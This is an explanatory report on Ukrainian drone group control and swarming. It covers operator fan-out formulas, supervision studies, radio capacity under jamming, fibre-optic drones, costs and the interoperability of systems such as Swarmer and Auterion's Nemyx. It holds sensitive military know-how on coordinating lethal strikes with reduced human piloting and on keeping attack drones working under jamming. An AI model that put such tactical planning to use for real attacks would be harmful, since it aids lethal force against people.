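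Statements from 2026 have not replaced the combat figures of three and eight. On the May earnings call, Fink said one operator could control "large numbers" of systems but gave no figure. In October 2025, Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that one operator could potentially control 20 or more drones, but that the numbers in practice were lower, mainly because people still had to prepare each drone physically.

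In the newer work on FPV drones, the software has to manage a group that shrinks with every strike, rather than count each bomber's remaining munitions. A wrong choice of target wastes a drone. Fink told investors that the company has also demonstrated an autonomous seek-and-hit operation in Japan with small, expendable drones, but a demonstration there does not reproduce the jamming and gunfire of the Ukrainian front.

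Swarmer also wants to include ground robots. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, Kupriienko described plans for flying drones to work with robotic grenade launchers on wheels. By September 2026, Swarmer had agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian maker of ground drones, for $224 million, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Swarmer купує українського розробника наземних дронів Ratel Robotics за 224 млн дол* (2026). In 2025, Kupriienko said that such vehicles got stuck in bushes and drove into rivers that were not on the map. Kryzhanivska reported in May 2026 that Swarmer was still looking for a way to make ground vehicles navigate reliably.

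## How much time does group control save, and how many drones can one person handle?

Group control saves time mainly from the second strike onward. The flight out often takes more than 20 minutes, The New York Times reported, and a pilot who flies one drone at a time has to repeat it for each attack.

### Four strikes in 80 minutes or in 26

In a simplified example, a unit attacks one position with four drones, each flight takes 20 minutes, and every drone arrives. A pilot who flies them one at a time, launching each as soon as the previous one has hit, needs 80 minutes. If software instead brings all four to a waiting point near the target, as Pasika does, the pilot attacks with one every two minutes.

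| | Strikes at minute | Time from first strike to last | Time the pilot flies by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone at a time | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Drones gathered nearby | 20, 22, 24, 26 | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

The first strike comes at the same moment in both cases, but surviving soldiers then have 20 minutes to find new cover in one case and only two minutes in the other. The first strike comes earlier only if drones are already in the air nearby when someone spots the target. A drone two kilometres away flying at 60 kilometres an hour then arrives in two minutes, but the unit has to keep drones in the air without knowing whether a target will appear.

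The example leaves out failed attacks. With a success rate of 25 per cent, the middle of the range for Jajcay's FPV team, four drones have a 68 per cent chance of at least one success, whether they attack over six minutes or sixty. That figure assumes that each failure is independent, but a jammer that stops the first drone may well stop the next three. A pilot who flies one drone at a time has 20 minutes between strikes to try another route, but would have much less time to adjust if the other three drones were already near the target.

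If all four drones take off together, the last one needs enough battery to fly for 26 minutes instead of 20. Launching them two minutes apart avoids this without changing the strike times. The example leaves out the work of the ground crews who prepare each drone and the time a pilot needs to make sense of a new camera picture.

Group control saves more pilots in a long attack. To keep up one strike every two minutes with 20-minute flights, a unit needs ten drones in the air at a time. That takes ten pilots if each drone needs its own, or one if software flies all but the last two minutes of each flight. The attack also uses 30 drones an hour, so the unit could run out of prepared drones long before the pilot gets tired.

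### Coordination without group-control software

Pilots can also attack in quick succession without this software. Serhii, a drone pilot and the chief technical consultant of the Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that the brigade used three Bumblebees and one standard FPV drone to attack a Russian howitzer in a bunker with a log roof. The four drones struck two minutes or less apart and destroyed the gun. The Bumblebee is a quadcopter with terminal guidance, supplied by a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Serhii said there had been many similar attacks.

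Four strikes at that pace take six minutes at most, the same as in the example with the gathered drones. But the account does not attribute the strikes to group-control software or give the number of pilots. Several pilots may have flown one drone each and agreed on the timing.

The software therefore mainly reduces the number of pilots needed. Four pilots who each fly for 20 minutes or more spend at least 80 minutes of working time on the attack. One pilot with four gathered drones spends 26 minutes, including the time when software does the flying. A commander can easily justify using four pilots against a howitzer, but would find it harder to justify using them against two soldiers crossing a field. Serhii said that Bumblebee teams take on only important missions, mainly hunting artillery and supply vehicles behind Russian lines.

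### Five bombers, one pilot

Lasar's Group, the National Guard unit whose pilots each run up to five bombers, has a stronger reason to automate the flight. Mukhina, citing the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, writes that its bombers may have to fly 35 to 60 kilometres to a target, which takes more than 25 minutes each way. A mass raid needs one pilot per bomber without automation, but route-planning software lets a pilot connect to each bomber for only the few minutes needed to line up its strike.

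If the flight each way takes 25 minutes and each bomber spends five minutes at the target, a pilot flying one bomber by hand would be busy for 55 minutes, and five pilots would work a total of 275 minutes. One pilot using the software would carry out the five strikes one after another between minutes 25 and 50, and the last bomber would land at minute 75. Even if that pilot watched the screen throughout, the raid would take 73 per cent less working time.

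However, the raid itself takes 75 minutes instead of 55, because four of the bombers have to wait their turn or take off later. A unit short of pilots will probably accept the delay, but if the target is about to move, the extra 20 minutes could matter more than the four pilots.

Chulyk, Sine's chief executive, told Oboronka that reconnaissance accounted for 70 to 80 per cent of the current need for autonomy. With Sine's modules, a Mavic flies to an observation point, works there for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. One operator can run several drones this way, but someone still has to study the video. One person may be able to watch three cameras pointed at quiet roads but not three pointed at an assault.

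### The fan-out formula

Researchers on human control of robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can keep usefully employed at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort, which researchers usually measure as a time, is what the person must put in to get the robot working properly again. In the form that Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, use, the formula is

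fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a drone flies alone for 25 minutes and then needs a pilot for five, the formula gives 25 ÷ 5 + 1, or six drones per pilot. Each drone occupies the pilot for five minutes out of every 30, so six drones fill the pilot's time completely. An FPV drone flown manually throughout has a neglect time of zero, so the formula gives one.

Six drones is close to the five bombers of Lasar's Group, but this is weak evidence for the formula because the five-minute interaction time is an assumption. An interaction time of two minutes would give 13.5 drones, and ten minutes would give 3.5. The calculation also leaves out the flight home. A bomber that flies unattended both ways has a neglect time of 50 minutes, which raises the result from six to 11.

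Interaction time is hard to measure even in a laboratory, since much of it consists of thinking. An observer can't easily tell whether someone looking at a screen is solving a problem or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure the fan-out and how long the robots stay active, and calculate the interaction effort from those. Applied to Lasar's Group, this method would give 6.25 minutes of attention per bomber if five bombers were the most one person could handle and each flew alone for 25 minutes. The unit may well have chosen five for other reasons, such as the number of bombers it can spare.

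### When every drone needs attention at once

The formula uses averages and assumes that each drone needs help when the pilot is free. Six bombers that take off together all arrive at minute 25, but the pilot can line up only one strike at a time, so the other five have to wait.

| Drone | Its attack begins | Wait if all six launch together | Wait if they launch five minutes apart |
|---|---|---|---|
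| 1 | minute 25 | none | none |
| 2 | minute 30 | 5 minutes | none |
| 3 | minute 35 | 10 minutes | none |
| 4 | minute 40 | 15 minutes | none |
| 5 | minute 45 | 20 minutes | none |
| 6 | minute 50 | 25 minutes | none |

If the six drones launch together, they spend a total of 75 minutes waiting, and the last one is in the air for twice as long as planned before its attack begins. Staggering the launches eliminates the waiting without delaying any attack, because the pilot needs five minutes for each drone either way.

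Even the staggered schedule has no spare time, so if the first attack takes eight minutes, every later drone waits three minutes. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, a pilot is busy 100 per cent of the time with six drones, 83 per cent with five and 67 per cent with four. On these assumptions, four drones is more realistic than the formula's six.

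The order in which a person helps the waiting drones also matters. If one drone needs two minutes of help and another needs eight, the second to be helped waits two minutes when the operator starts with the short job and eight when they start with the long one. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, simulated robots surveying an area. They covered ground much faster when the operator used a better order than first come, first served. The study also found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out formula predicts. This seems to contradict the more cautious estimates, but the result concerns variation in the robots' and operator's times and the order of service. People also overlook robots that need help, and changing the order of service doesn't correct for that.

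A simultaneous attack can't be staggered, so it still takes one pilot per drone if pilots fly the final approach by hand. Terminal guidance could reduce the number of pilots, because a pilot who has marked a target can move on to the next drone while software completes the approach. But the pilot then has only seconds to look at each target, which may be too little time to judge it properly.

### Problems the operator does not notice

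To test the effect of waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in three of the four versions of the software, gave the orders to arm and fire.

Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a drone's problem once they turned to it. Queueing added an average of 35 seconds. The largest delay, 264 seconds, came from problems the operator had not noticed. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, and others let a drone fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it.

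Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In the bomber example, an average wait of five minutes cuts the result from six drones to 3.5. In the experiment's busier sessions, waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. Reductions of that size would cut six drones to between two and four.

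More automation did not remove the problem. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, and the predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent. The operators who struggled most had software that warned them when several drones would soon need attention at once and suggested moving one of the strikes. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and moving one strike sometimes caused a new clash later. This suggests that a unit should set staggered strike times before launch rather than have the pilot rearrange them during the raid. Only three people used each version, though, so the differences between the versions are uncertain.

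The number of drones a pilot can handle also depends on how much the pilot trusts them. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. A pilot who expects jamming may check on a drone that is flying well. Two one-minute checks during each 25-minute flight would raise the attention per drone from five minutes to seven and lower the fan-out from six to 4.3. When Perkins and colleagues tested their model on people, the two most widely used older formulas both gave results that were too high.

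### Five vehicles, 50 and 100

Much larger numbers appear in news reports and policy papers. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from a British defence research institute, describes 100 drones as possible today and contrasts this with a 2007 study that put the limit at five vehicles, even with perfect automation. The original research is more careful than this contrast makes it look.

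The limit of five appears in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007). The paper reports a model of a mission against air defences in which performance was best with two to four armed drones and fell significantly beyond about five. It does not present this as a limit for every system. Its review of earlier simulations found that operators could handle more drones when software did more of the work. In all of the studies below, software kept the aircraft in stable flight.

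| What else the software did | Most vehicles per person |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Helped with navigation, or gave alerts | 2 |
| Helped with navigation and proposed mission decisions | 4 to 5 |
| Did all the navigation and also helped with mission decisions | 8 to 12 |

The highest figure, 12, came from a study of Tomahawk cruise missiles, whose operators do little beyond choosing a target. The reviewers judged the levels of automation after the fact, and "effective control" often meant only that an expert observer found the performance acceptable. The table is therefore weak evidence for any exact number, though it is good evidence of a trend.

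Later demonstrations with more drones tested other things. In August 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 drones at once, in two groups of 25, with two operators, an average of at most 25 drones per operator. The drones exchanged information and followed leaders. The operators managed the drones' behaviour and technical condition, but neither had to fly 25 attacks.

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California, according to the US Department of Defense. The test showed that a large group of drones could make collective decisions in flight, but it did not measure how many attacks one person could supervise.

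The best evidence on one person supervising about 100 robots comes from an exercise that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held at a US Army training site in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two trained commanders, who took turns directing flying and ground robots. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site, and could use it to order tasks such as surveying the outside of a building. Software chose suitable robots near the location, and each robot planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could take over its task.

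Sensors and a computer model estimated the commander's workload throughout. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were in the overload range. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that the commanders crossed this threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions. In combat, a few minutes of overload that may be harmless in an exercise could come when a Ukrainian bomber needs its pilot.

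In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compared the commanders, who did not drive the robots, to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. The older formulas do not cover this way of working because, as Perkins (2025) points out in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, they assume that a person deals with one robot at a time. One image from the project shows the robots starting a mission in six groups. If a commander thinks about six groups instead of 100 robots, the result conflicts much less with the older studies than it first appears to.

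The conditions were also much easier than at the front in Ukraine. Printed markers represented enemies and civilians, and some missions combined real robots with virtual ones. The robots used a mobile-phone network that dropped out when they lost line of sight to the base station, but no enemy was trying to jam it. Another team in the same programme set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes tests at five sites over four years. The team used the early tests to redesign the system and its controls before it could consistently field large groups.

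Pasika has the same gap between ordering a group and guiding each drone. One pilot may keep dozens of drones waiting but can attack with only one at a time.

### When the group changes size

Most studies of operators keep the number of robots fixed, but an attack group shrinks with every strike and loss. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. In two online experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload.

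After a small increase in the number of drones, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if they still felt the effort of following the larger group. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell after large increases and improved after large decreases. Several people described sudden jumps as stressful.

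These results indicate that staggered launches have a second, modest advantage, because the group grows by one drone at a time. They also suggest that losing a drone or two may not immediately ease the pilot's workload. But counting coloured dots for seven seconds is very different from directing an attack, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring. They also reject the idea of a universal limit on how many robots one person can manage, since the number depends on the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour.

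### From nine people to three

Swarmer says its software cuts the crew needed from nine people to three. Kupriienko gave this figure to Defense One, and Cherevko gives it for a group of three drones.

Even after a two-thirds cut, Swarmer's crew still has one person for every drone in a typical group of three. Lasar's Group reports five drones per person, but it counts only the pilot, while Swarmer also counts the people who plan the mission and the route. Swarmer's ratio would improve if the same crew could handle the groups of eight that a Ukrainian officer reported, but the reports give no crew size for those missions.

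It is also unclear who the original nine people are. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, an American news report, says each drone would need its own pilot without such software, which accounts for three of them. The other six presumably include navigators and planners, but neither Defense One nor Cherevko lists their jobs.

Counting support staff could reduce the percentage saving further. RUSI notes that drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly support each drone operator in Ukraine. If a group of three drones needed six such people with or without the software, and they were not already counted among the nine, the software would cut the total from 15 people to nine, or by 40 per cent instead of 67.

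Some of the savings may come from needing less training rather than fewer people. Defense One suggests that ordinary soldiers who can set out the basics of a mission could replace highly trained pilots. Serhii said the Bumblebee at first needed a professional pilot, but a beginner can now fly it. But automation can also add work. Yevhen Lesin of the 412th Nemesis brigade, a Ukrainian drone unit, warned in Oboronka's report that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people.

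## What limits a group of drones in practice?

Even a pilot who could manage 20 drones at once would need a radio link that could carry all their camera feeds, and jammers can break that link. A ground crew also has to prepare every drone before launch, and drones that can coordinate cost several times as much as ordinary ones.

### Why video fills a radio channel

All the drones on a radio channel share the limited amount of data it can carry each second. Position messages use very little of it. If a drone reports its position, speed and battery level in a 50-byte (400-bit) message five times a second, it sends 2 kilobits a second. A video feed good enough to steer by might need 2 megabits a second, a thousand times as much. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any Ukrainian system.

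A channel that carries 10 megabits a second has room for five video feeds of 2 megabits a second each. In theory it could carry position reports from 5,000 drones, although addresses, error checks and gaps between messages would greatly reduce that number. An app can show 20 drones as symbols on a map and open the video only for the one that a pilot is flying. That takes 2.04 megabits a second, compared with 40 if all 20 sent video. The saving disappears in a massed attack, when several pilots need video at once.

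Russian forces also struggled to strike an area at long range with more than ten piloted drones at once, according to Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare. Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* reports his remarks, which date from July 2026. Pavlenko did not specifically attribute the problem to radio capacity, and a shortage of pilots could have the same effect.

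### The overload in Swarmer's early missions

SAN and Cherevko both reported that the drones in Swarmer's early missions overloaded their networks by sending one another too much information. Neither report specifies the kind of data, but position messages are an unlikely cause. If eight drones each send their position separately to the other seven, the total is 112 kilobits a second, about 1 per cent of the channel in the example. Just three drones each sending video separately to the other two would need 12 megabits a second, which would fill the channel.

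The simplest remedy is to send less data. A drone can broadcast one message to the whole group instead of a copy to each member, or send a target's coordinates instead of a picture. Swarmer's operator can transmit only once a minute, mainly to protect against jamming. Drones that fly close together need to share their positions more often. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about 167 metres in ten seconds, so if it sends its position only once in that time, the position its neighbours have for it may be wrong by that distance.

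Swarmer is also seeking better radios, and in April 2026 it announced a partnership with HIMERA, a Ukrainian maker of tactical radios. According to TechUkraine's *The Contested-Environment Standard* (2026), the companies want to build frequency hopping into Swarmer's next generation of software, so that drone makers do not have to match radios and swarm software themselves. Frequency hopping means that the sender and receiver switch together between many frequencies in an order the enemy does not know. The enemy must then guess the next frequency or spread the jamming over all of them. This protects messages from jamming but adds no capacity, so it would not have prevented the overload. The companies have signed a memorandum of understanding, which shows that they have a plan but does not show that they have a working product.

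In a mesh network, each drone can relay messages for the others, so data can take another route if a hill blocks one or a drone crashes. Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* says that terrain, distance and interference still weaken every link, and that the connection fails if too few drones remain to pass messages on. Relaying also uses energy that a drone needs for flying.

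Relaying takes up capacity too. If two drones in turn relay a third drone's video over the same channel, the channel carries the video three times and needs 6 megabits a second instead of 2. Drones in the middle of a large group can spend more time relaying other drones' messages than sending their own. Engineers can reduce this load by splitting the group into smaller ones on separate frequencies.

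Russia's use of mesh networks is better documented than Ukraine's. Militarnyi reports that Russian forces have used them widely since autumn 2025, mostly in mass launches of Shahed-type drones. In November 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, listed modems in three frequency ranges, some captured and others detected on the air. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian Shahed and Gerbera drones form radio network for real-time control* (2025), he said such a network was difficult to jam because it formed an entire web. Militarnyi found little public information about Ukrainian mesh products, partly because satellite links compete with them.

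### Can the enemy jam a group that flies without GPS?

An enemy can still attack the radio link to a group of drones that navigates without GPS. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wrote in November 2026 that grouped drones are "invulnerable" to enemy electronic warfare because they fly to their destination without GPS, but this protects them only from jamming aimed at satellite navigation. In the same announcement, the ministry says that "secure communications" keep the drones on course and that an operator switches between them and flies each one by hand in the final minutes.

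Jamming reduces the amount of data that a channel can carry. A formula that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948 gives the maximum:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the data rate in bits per second, B is the channel width in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. For a channel 5 megahertz wide, the formula gives these results.

| Signal power compared with noise | Maximum data rate | Video feeds of 2 megabits |
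|---|---|---|
| Three times as strong | 10 megabits a second | 5 |
| Equally strong | 5 megabits a second | 2 |
| One-tenth as strong | 0.69 megabits a second | None |

Real radios perform worse than this, and many lose the connection completely well before the last row. Still, even the last row would in theory leave room for more than 300 position reports. Under moderate jamming, the drones could therefore still avoid one another and follow their routes while their pilot had no usable picture. The pilot needs that picture most during the final approach, when the drone is often closest to a jammer.

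If the link fails on the way out, software can keep the drone on its route for as long as it can determine the drone's position. Radio positioning depends on signals that the enemy can also jam, but a camera that compares the ground with a stored map could supply the position without radio. The ministry does not say which method its drones use. If the link fails during the last minutes, the drone needs terminal guidance or instructions to turn back.

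The ministry's example is also fairly favourable, because cargo drones deliver to Ukrainian soldiers, while attack drones often have to approach equipment that has its own jammer. More deliveries would not prove that a group can attack through heavy jamming.

SAN reports that direct communication between drones makes them less vulnerable to jamming. This is plausible partly because the drones can be much closer to each other than to the jammer. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a drone 200 metres away arrives 2,500 times as strong as one from an equally powerful jammer 10 kilometres away. A jammer that cuts off the operator may therefore leave the drones in contact with each other. They could then finish a task they had already been given, but the operator could not call off the attack or take over.

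Most other remedies also try to reduce the harm from a lost link. The Ukrainian Week, a Ukrainian magazine, notes that even drones with AI functions need a remote operator's oversight, and that extra channels improve the chances of keeping control. Mukhina reports that Farsight Vision, a Ukrainian software company, models where enemy jamming and radio dead zones lie so that FPV pilots can avoid them. DevDroid, which makes ground robots, lets its machines drive themselves across short stretches without a connection before the operator takes over again.

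### Groups on fibre-optic cables

Ukraine's National Guard has mostly switched to drones that need no radio link. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones the Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only the Guard, but the Guard includes Lasar's Group, whose pilots each run up to five bombers. Group control would be far less useful to the Guard if it worked only by radio.

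A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so a radio jammer can't interrupt them. Each drone has its own cable, so five drones can send video without competing for one channel. The Lithuanian manufacturer Baltic Viper told Janes, a defence publisher, that the enemy also can't locate the pilot by tracking radio signals between the drone and the ground station. This matters more when one person controls a group, because a strike on that person would stop several drones.

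The U.S. Army largely agrees with the manufacturer, which has an interest in praising the cable. Its *Fiber Optic Drones* describes the drones' electronic emissions as extremely weak and hard to detect. Methods of defeating the drones required physical access to the cable and had not been very successful.

DroneXL (2026) argues that a cable several kilometres long will break in wind, vegetation and rough terrain. Soldiers near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, told Kyiv Post's *Drone War, Up Close* that their coils could be up to 20 kilometres long, but that longer coils weighed more and drained the battery sooner. Khomenko's *Ukraine Unveils Dual-Control FPV Drone That Stays Online* reports that Ukrainian soldiers have therefore tested an FPV drone with both a cable and a radio link. If the cable breaks, the pilot can continue by radio, but the enemy can then jam the drone.

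Group control works with fibre-optic drones. Hydra, a system from the Ukrainian company 3DTech, controls up to five fibre-optic FPV drones from one ground station, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian deftech company has developed a solution* (2026). The operator receives live video and can switch quickly between the drones. In August, RBC-Ukraine's *В Україні створили "розумний" комплекс з дронами на оптоволокні* (2026) reported that the system had a maximum range of 30 kilometres and could detect targets automatically. 3DTech intends Hydra for coordinated massed attacks.

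Units were already using Hydra by late September, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* (2026), an interview with 3DTech's managers. They were also testing remote control through Starlink, the satellite internet service. This would let the pilot work far from the ground station, but it would also bring back a radio link, between the ground station and a satellite instead of between the pilot and a drone near the target.

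Hydra's published features match group control rather than a swarm, because a person switches between the drones and, as with Pasika, can steer only one at a time into a target. Cables could also make it harder for drones to exchange tasks in flight. If two drones swap targets and cross paths, their cables cross. A drone that circles while waiting lays loops of cable that can snag. A crew can avoid some of these problems by giving each drone its own strip of ground and letting it hover instead of circle.

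### The people who prepare the drones

Swarmer's Kupriienko considers physical preparation the main obstacle to larger groups. "Each drone requires a team that will carry it, prepare it, check it," he told Euromaidan Press in October 2025. He added that someone fresh out of school could learn to use Swarmer's system in half an hour. Kupriienko sells the software, so he has a reason to attribute the limit to something else.

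Preparation limits how much working time group control can save. In an invented example, two people spend ten minutes preparing each drone, which then flies for 20 minutes. With one pilot per drone, each flight takes 40 minutes of working time, half for preparation and half for piloting. If group control leaves the pilot only the last two minutes, the total falls to 22 minutes. Piloting time falls by 90 per cent, but total working time falls by only 45 per cent. Software that replaced the pilot would save just two more minutes.

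Preparation time also limits how long a unit can keep up an attack. The drone team that Kyiv Post visited near Pokrovsk prepared several drones in under 20 minutes, fitting the cable coils and payloads. If "several" means four, one such team can supply about 12 drones an hour. An attack with one strike every two minutes uses 30 drones an hour, so three teams would have to prepare drones for a single pilot.

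Lesin of the Nemesis brigade warned that using ground robots to automate the launch does not necessarily reduce this work. Soldiers still have to load the drones, and someone has to bring the robot to the launch site and repair it. Ground robots are also difficult to automate. DevDroid's Oleh Fedoryshyn pointed out that Tesla needed ten years to make its autopilot work on cars, and Ukraine's cratered front-line tracks have no lane markings.

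A commander might accept a robot launcher that needs a larger crew if it keeps that crew farther from the front. DroneXL describes a Ukrainian ground robot, the Ratel H, that launched fibre-optic FPV drones so that their operators were less exposed.

### Do swarm-capable drones justify their price?

Andriy Chulyk, Sine's chief executive, estimated that an AI drone able to find and destroy a target in a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted FPV night drone with software that locks on to a target costs about $700. At those prices, the AI drone would have to succeed 2.9 to 4.3 times as often to match the piloted drone's cost per success.

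| Success rate of the $700 drone | Rate needed at $2,000 | Rate needed at $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 57 per cent | 86 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 86 per cent | Over 100 per cent |

An FPV drone that destroys itself can succeed only once. Even a $2,000 drone that never fails therefore costs more per success than a cheap drone that succeeds more than 35 per cent of the time. For a $3,000 drone, the threshold is 23 per cent. Missions by Jakub Jajcay's FPV team succeeded about 20 to 30 per cent of the time, so in similar conditions the more expensive drone would have to be very reliable to match the cheap drone's cost per success. The more expensive drone has the greatest advantage where jamming, distance or darkness causes most cheap drones to fail.

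The company Sine argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones in difficult conditions. Ten simpler drones at $700 each cost $7,000, so the replacement would save $4,000 to $5,000. But one drone can match the average result of ten only if the simpler ones succeed no more than 10 per cent of the time. The claim is easier to defend if a unit needs only one hit. If each simpler drone has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten have a 65 per cent chance of at least one hit, so a single automated drone would need a 65 per cent success rate to match them.

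The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, prefers to upgrade cheap drones. Its communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, told Oboronka that automatic target lock makes a radio-controlled drone two to four times more effective.

Both companies recommend what they sell. The Fourth Law makes add-on modules that detect or follow targets. According to DRONE.UA's *Sine Engineering will present a communication and navigation platform for UAVs* (2025), Sine supplies communications, satellite-free navigation and coordination between drones. A swarm-capable drone would need all three.

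The two claims can both be true, because they are probably based on different drones and missions. Suppose a basic FPV drone succeeds in 5 per cent of difficult missions. By Savanevskyi's estimate, target lock would raise that to between 10 and 20 per cent, while a drone worth ten basic ones would reach 50 per cent. The table also includes the working times from the preparation example, which are 40 minutes for each piloted flight and 22 for each flight under group control.

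| Drone | Success rate | Cost per success | Working time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700, twice as effective as the basic drone | 10 per cent | $7,000 | 400 minutes |
| $700, four times as effective | 20 per cent | $3,500 | 200 minutes |
| Swarm-capable, $2,000 | 50 per cent | $4,000 | 44 minutes |
| Swarm-capable, $3,000 | 50 per cent | $6,000 | 44 minutes |

The cost ranges overlap, so the companies' estimates don't show which drone is cheaper to use. The working times differ much more. If target lock makes the cheap drone four times as effective, the swarm-capable drone costs $500 to $2,500 more per success but saves more than two and a half hours of work. A unit short of soldiers might be willing to pay the difference. However, the advantage depends entirely on the assumed 50 per cent success rate, and in Mukhina's report neither company supports its estimate with a measured rate.

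## How can drones from different makers work together?

A Ukrainian unit's drones often come from different companies and may not work as a group. Sine Engineering alone supplies around 200 drone makers. Drones differ in their radios, their software and their flight controllers, the small computers that read a drone's sensors and set the speed of its motors. Because of these differences, two working drones may be unable to exchange messages.

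### What has to match

The drones first need radios that use the same frequencies and encode data the same way. They also need a shared message format, so that software on the receiving drone can tell which number is the latitude and which is the battery level.

Even then, the same number can refer to two different heights. Suppose a crew on a hill 180 metres above sea level orders two drones to fly at 250 metres. If one measures height from sea level and the other from the launch site, the first flies 70 metres above the hill and the second flies 250 metres above it. Both have followed the order, but any software that relies on their heights to prevent collisions will miscalculate the distance between them. Drones also differ in what they can do. A quadcopter can wait by hovering, while most fixed-wing drones, which fly like small aeroplanes, have to circle.

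Engineers can write a separate connection for every combination of control app and drone maker, but four apps and 50 makers would need 200 connections. With a common standard, each app and each maker needs only one connection, for a total of 54. A maker that changes its software then has to repair one connection instead of four.

### A common module or common software

One answer is to fit the same module to every drone, as Sine's customers do for radio links and navigation. If the module has its own radio, two drones can exchange data even when their other electronics are completely different. But the module adds cost and weight to each drone, and someone still has to connect it to each type of flight controller.

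The other way is to install common software on any flight computer that can run it. Auterion, a defence software company based in Virginia, sells a drone operating system called AuterionOS and a flight computer called Skynode. Any compatible drone can join an Auterion group through a simple software upgrade, according to DefenseMirror's *Swarm Technology to Control Attack Drones of Various Makes to be Introduced* (2025).

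Installing a software upgrade is much quicker than fitting new parts to thousands of drones, but it cannot add a radio or a more powerful computer. The maker of a basic FPV drone might have to add both before the upgrade was useful, which would be much like fitting a module. Swarmer's software has a similar limit because it usually comes with its own device.

Both approaches also make the buyer dependent on the supplier of the common part. Auterion (2025) says its system lets allies combine equipment "without vendor lock-in". A buyer can mix drones from several makers, but all of them have to work with Auterion's software.

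### What Nemyx coordinates

Auterion introduced Nemyx, its software for coordinating attack drones, in September 2025. People set the targets, while Nemyx divides them among the drones and handles the timing, according to Resilience Media's *Auterion demonstrates a multi-manufacturer drone strike under real conditions*. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*, which covers a later test in Florida, also lists navigation, formation flying, terminal guidance and keeping the drones out of one another's way among Nemyx's functions. Nemyx therefore automates the final approach, which Pasika leaves to a pilot. The operator assigns objectives and authorises lethal force.

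Timing is harder in a mixed group. In an invented example, a quadcopter 6 kilometres from a meeting point, flying at 90 kilometres an hour, needs four minutes to get there. A fixed-wing drone 20 kilometres away, flying at 120 kilometres an hour, needs ten. To arrive together, the quadcopter has to leave six minutes later. If a headwind slows the fixed-wing drone to 100 kilometres an hour, it needs 12 minutes, and the quadcopter has to wait another two. The software can make that correction only if it receives the fixed-wing drone's position and has information on how the quadcopter can wait.

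### The test in Germany

In December 2025 Auterion demonstrated a mixed group of eight FPV drones and two medium-range fixed-wing drones to government customers in Munich. Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* reports that the drones came from the Dutch company DeltaQuad and from one German and one Ukrainian company that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, would not name. Militarnyi's *Nemyx System Tested in Germany*, relying on Auterion's account, reports that the drones hit two model tanks at the same time.

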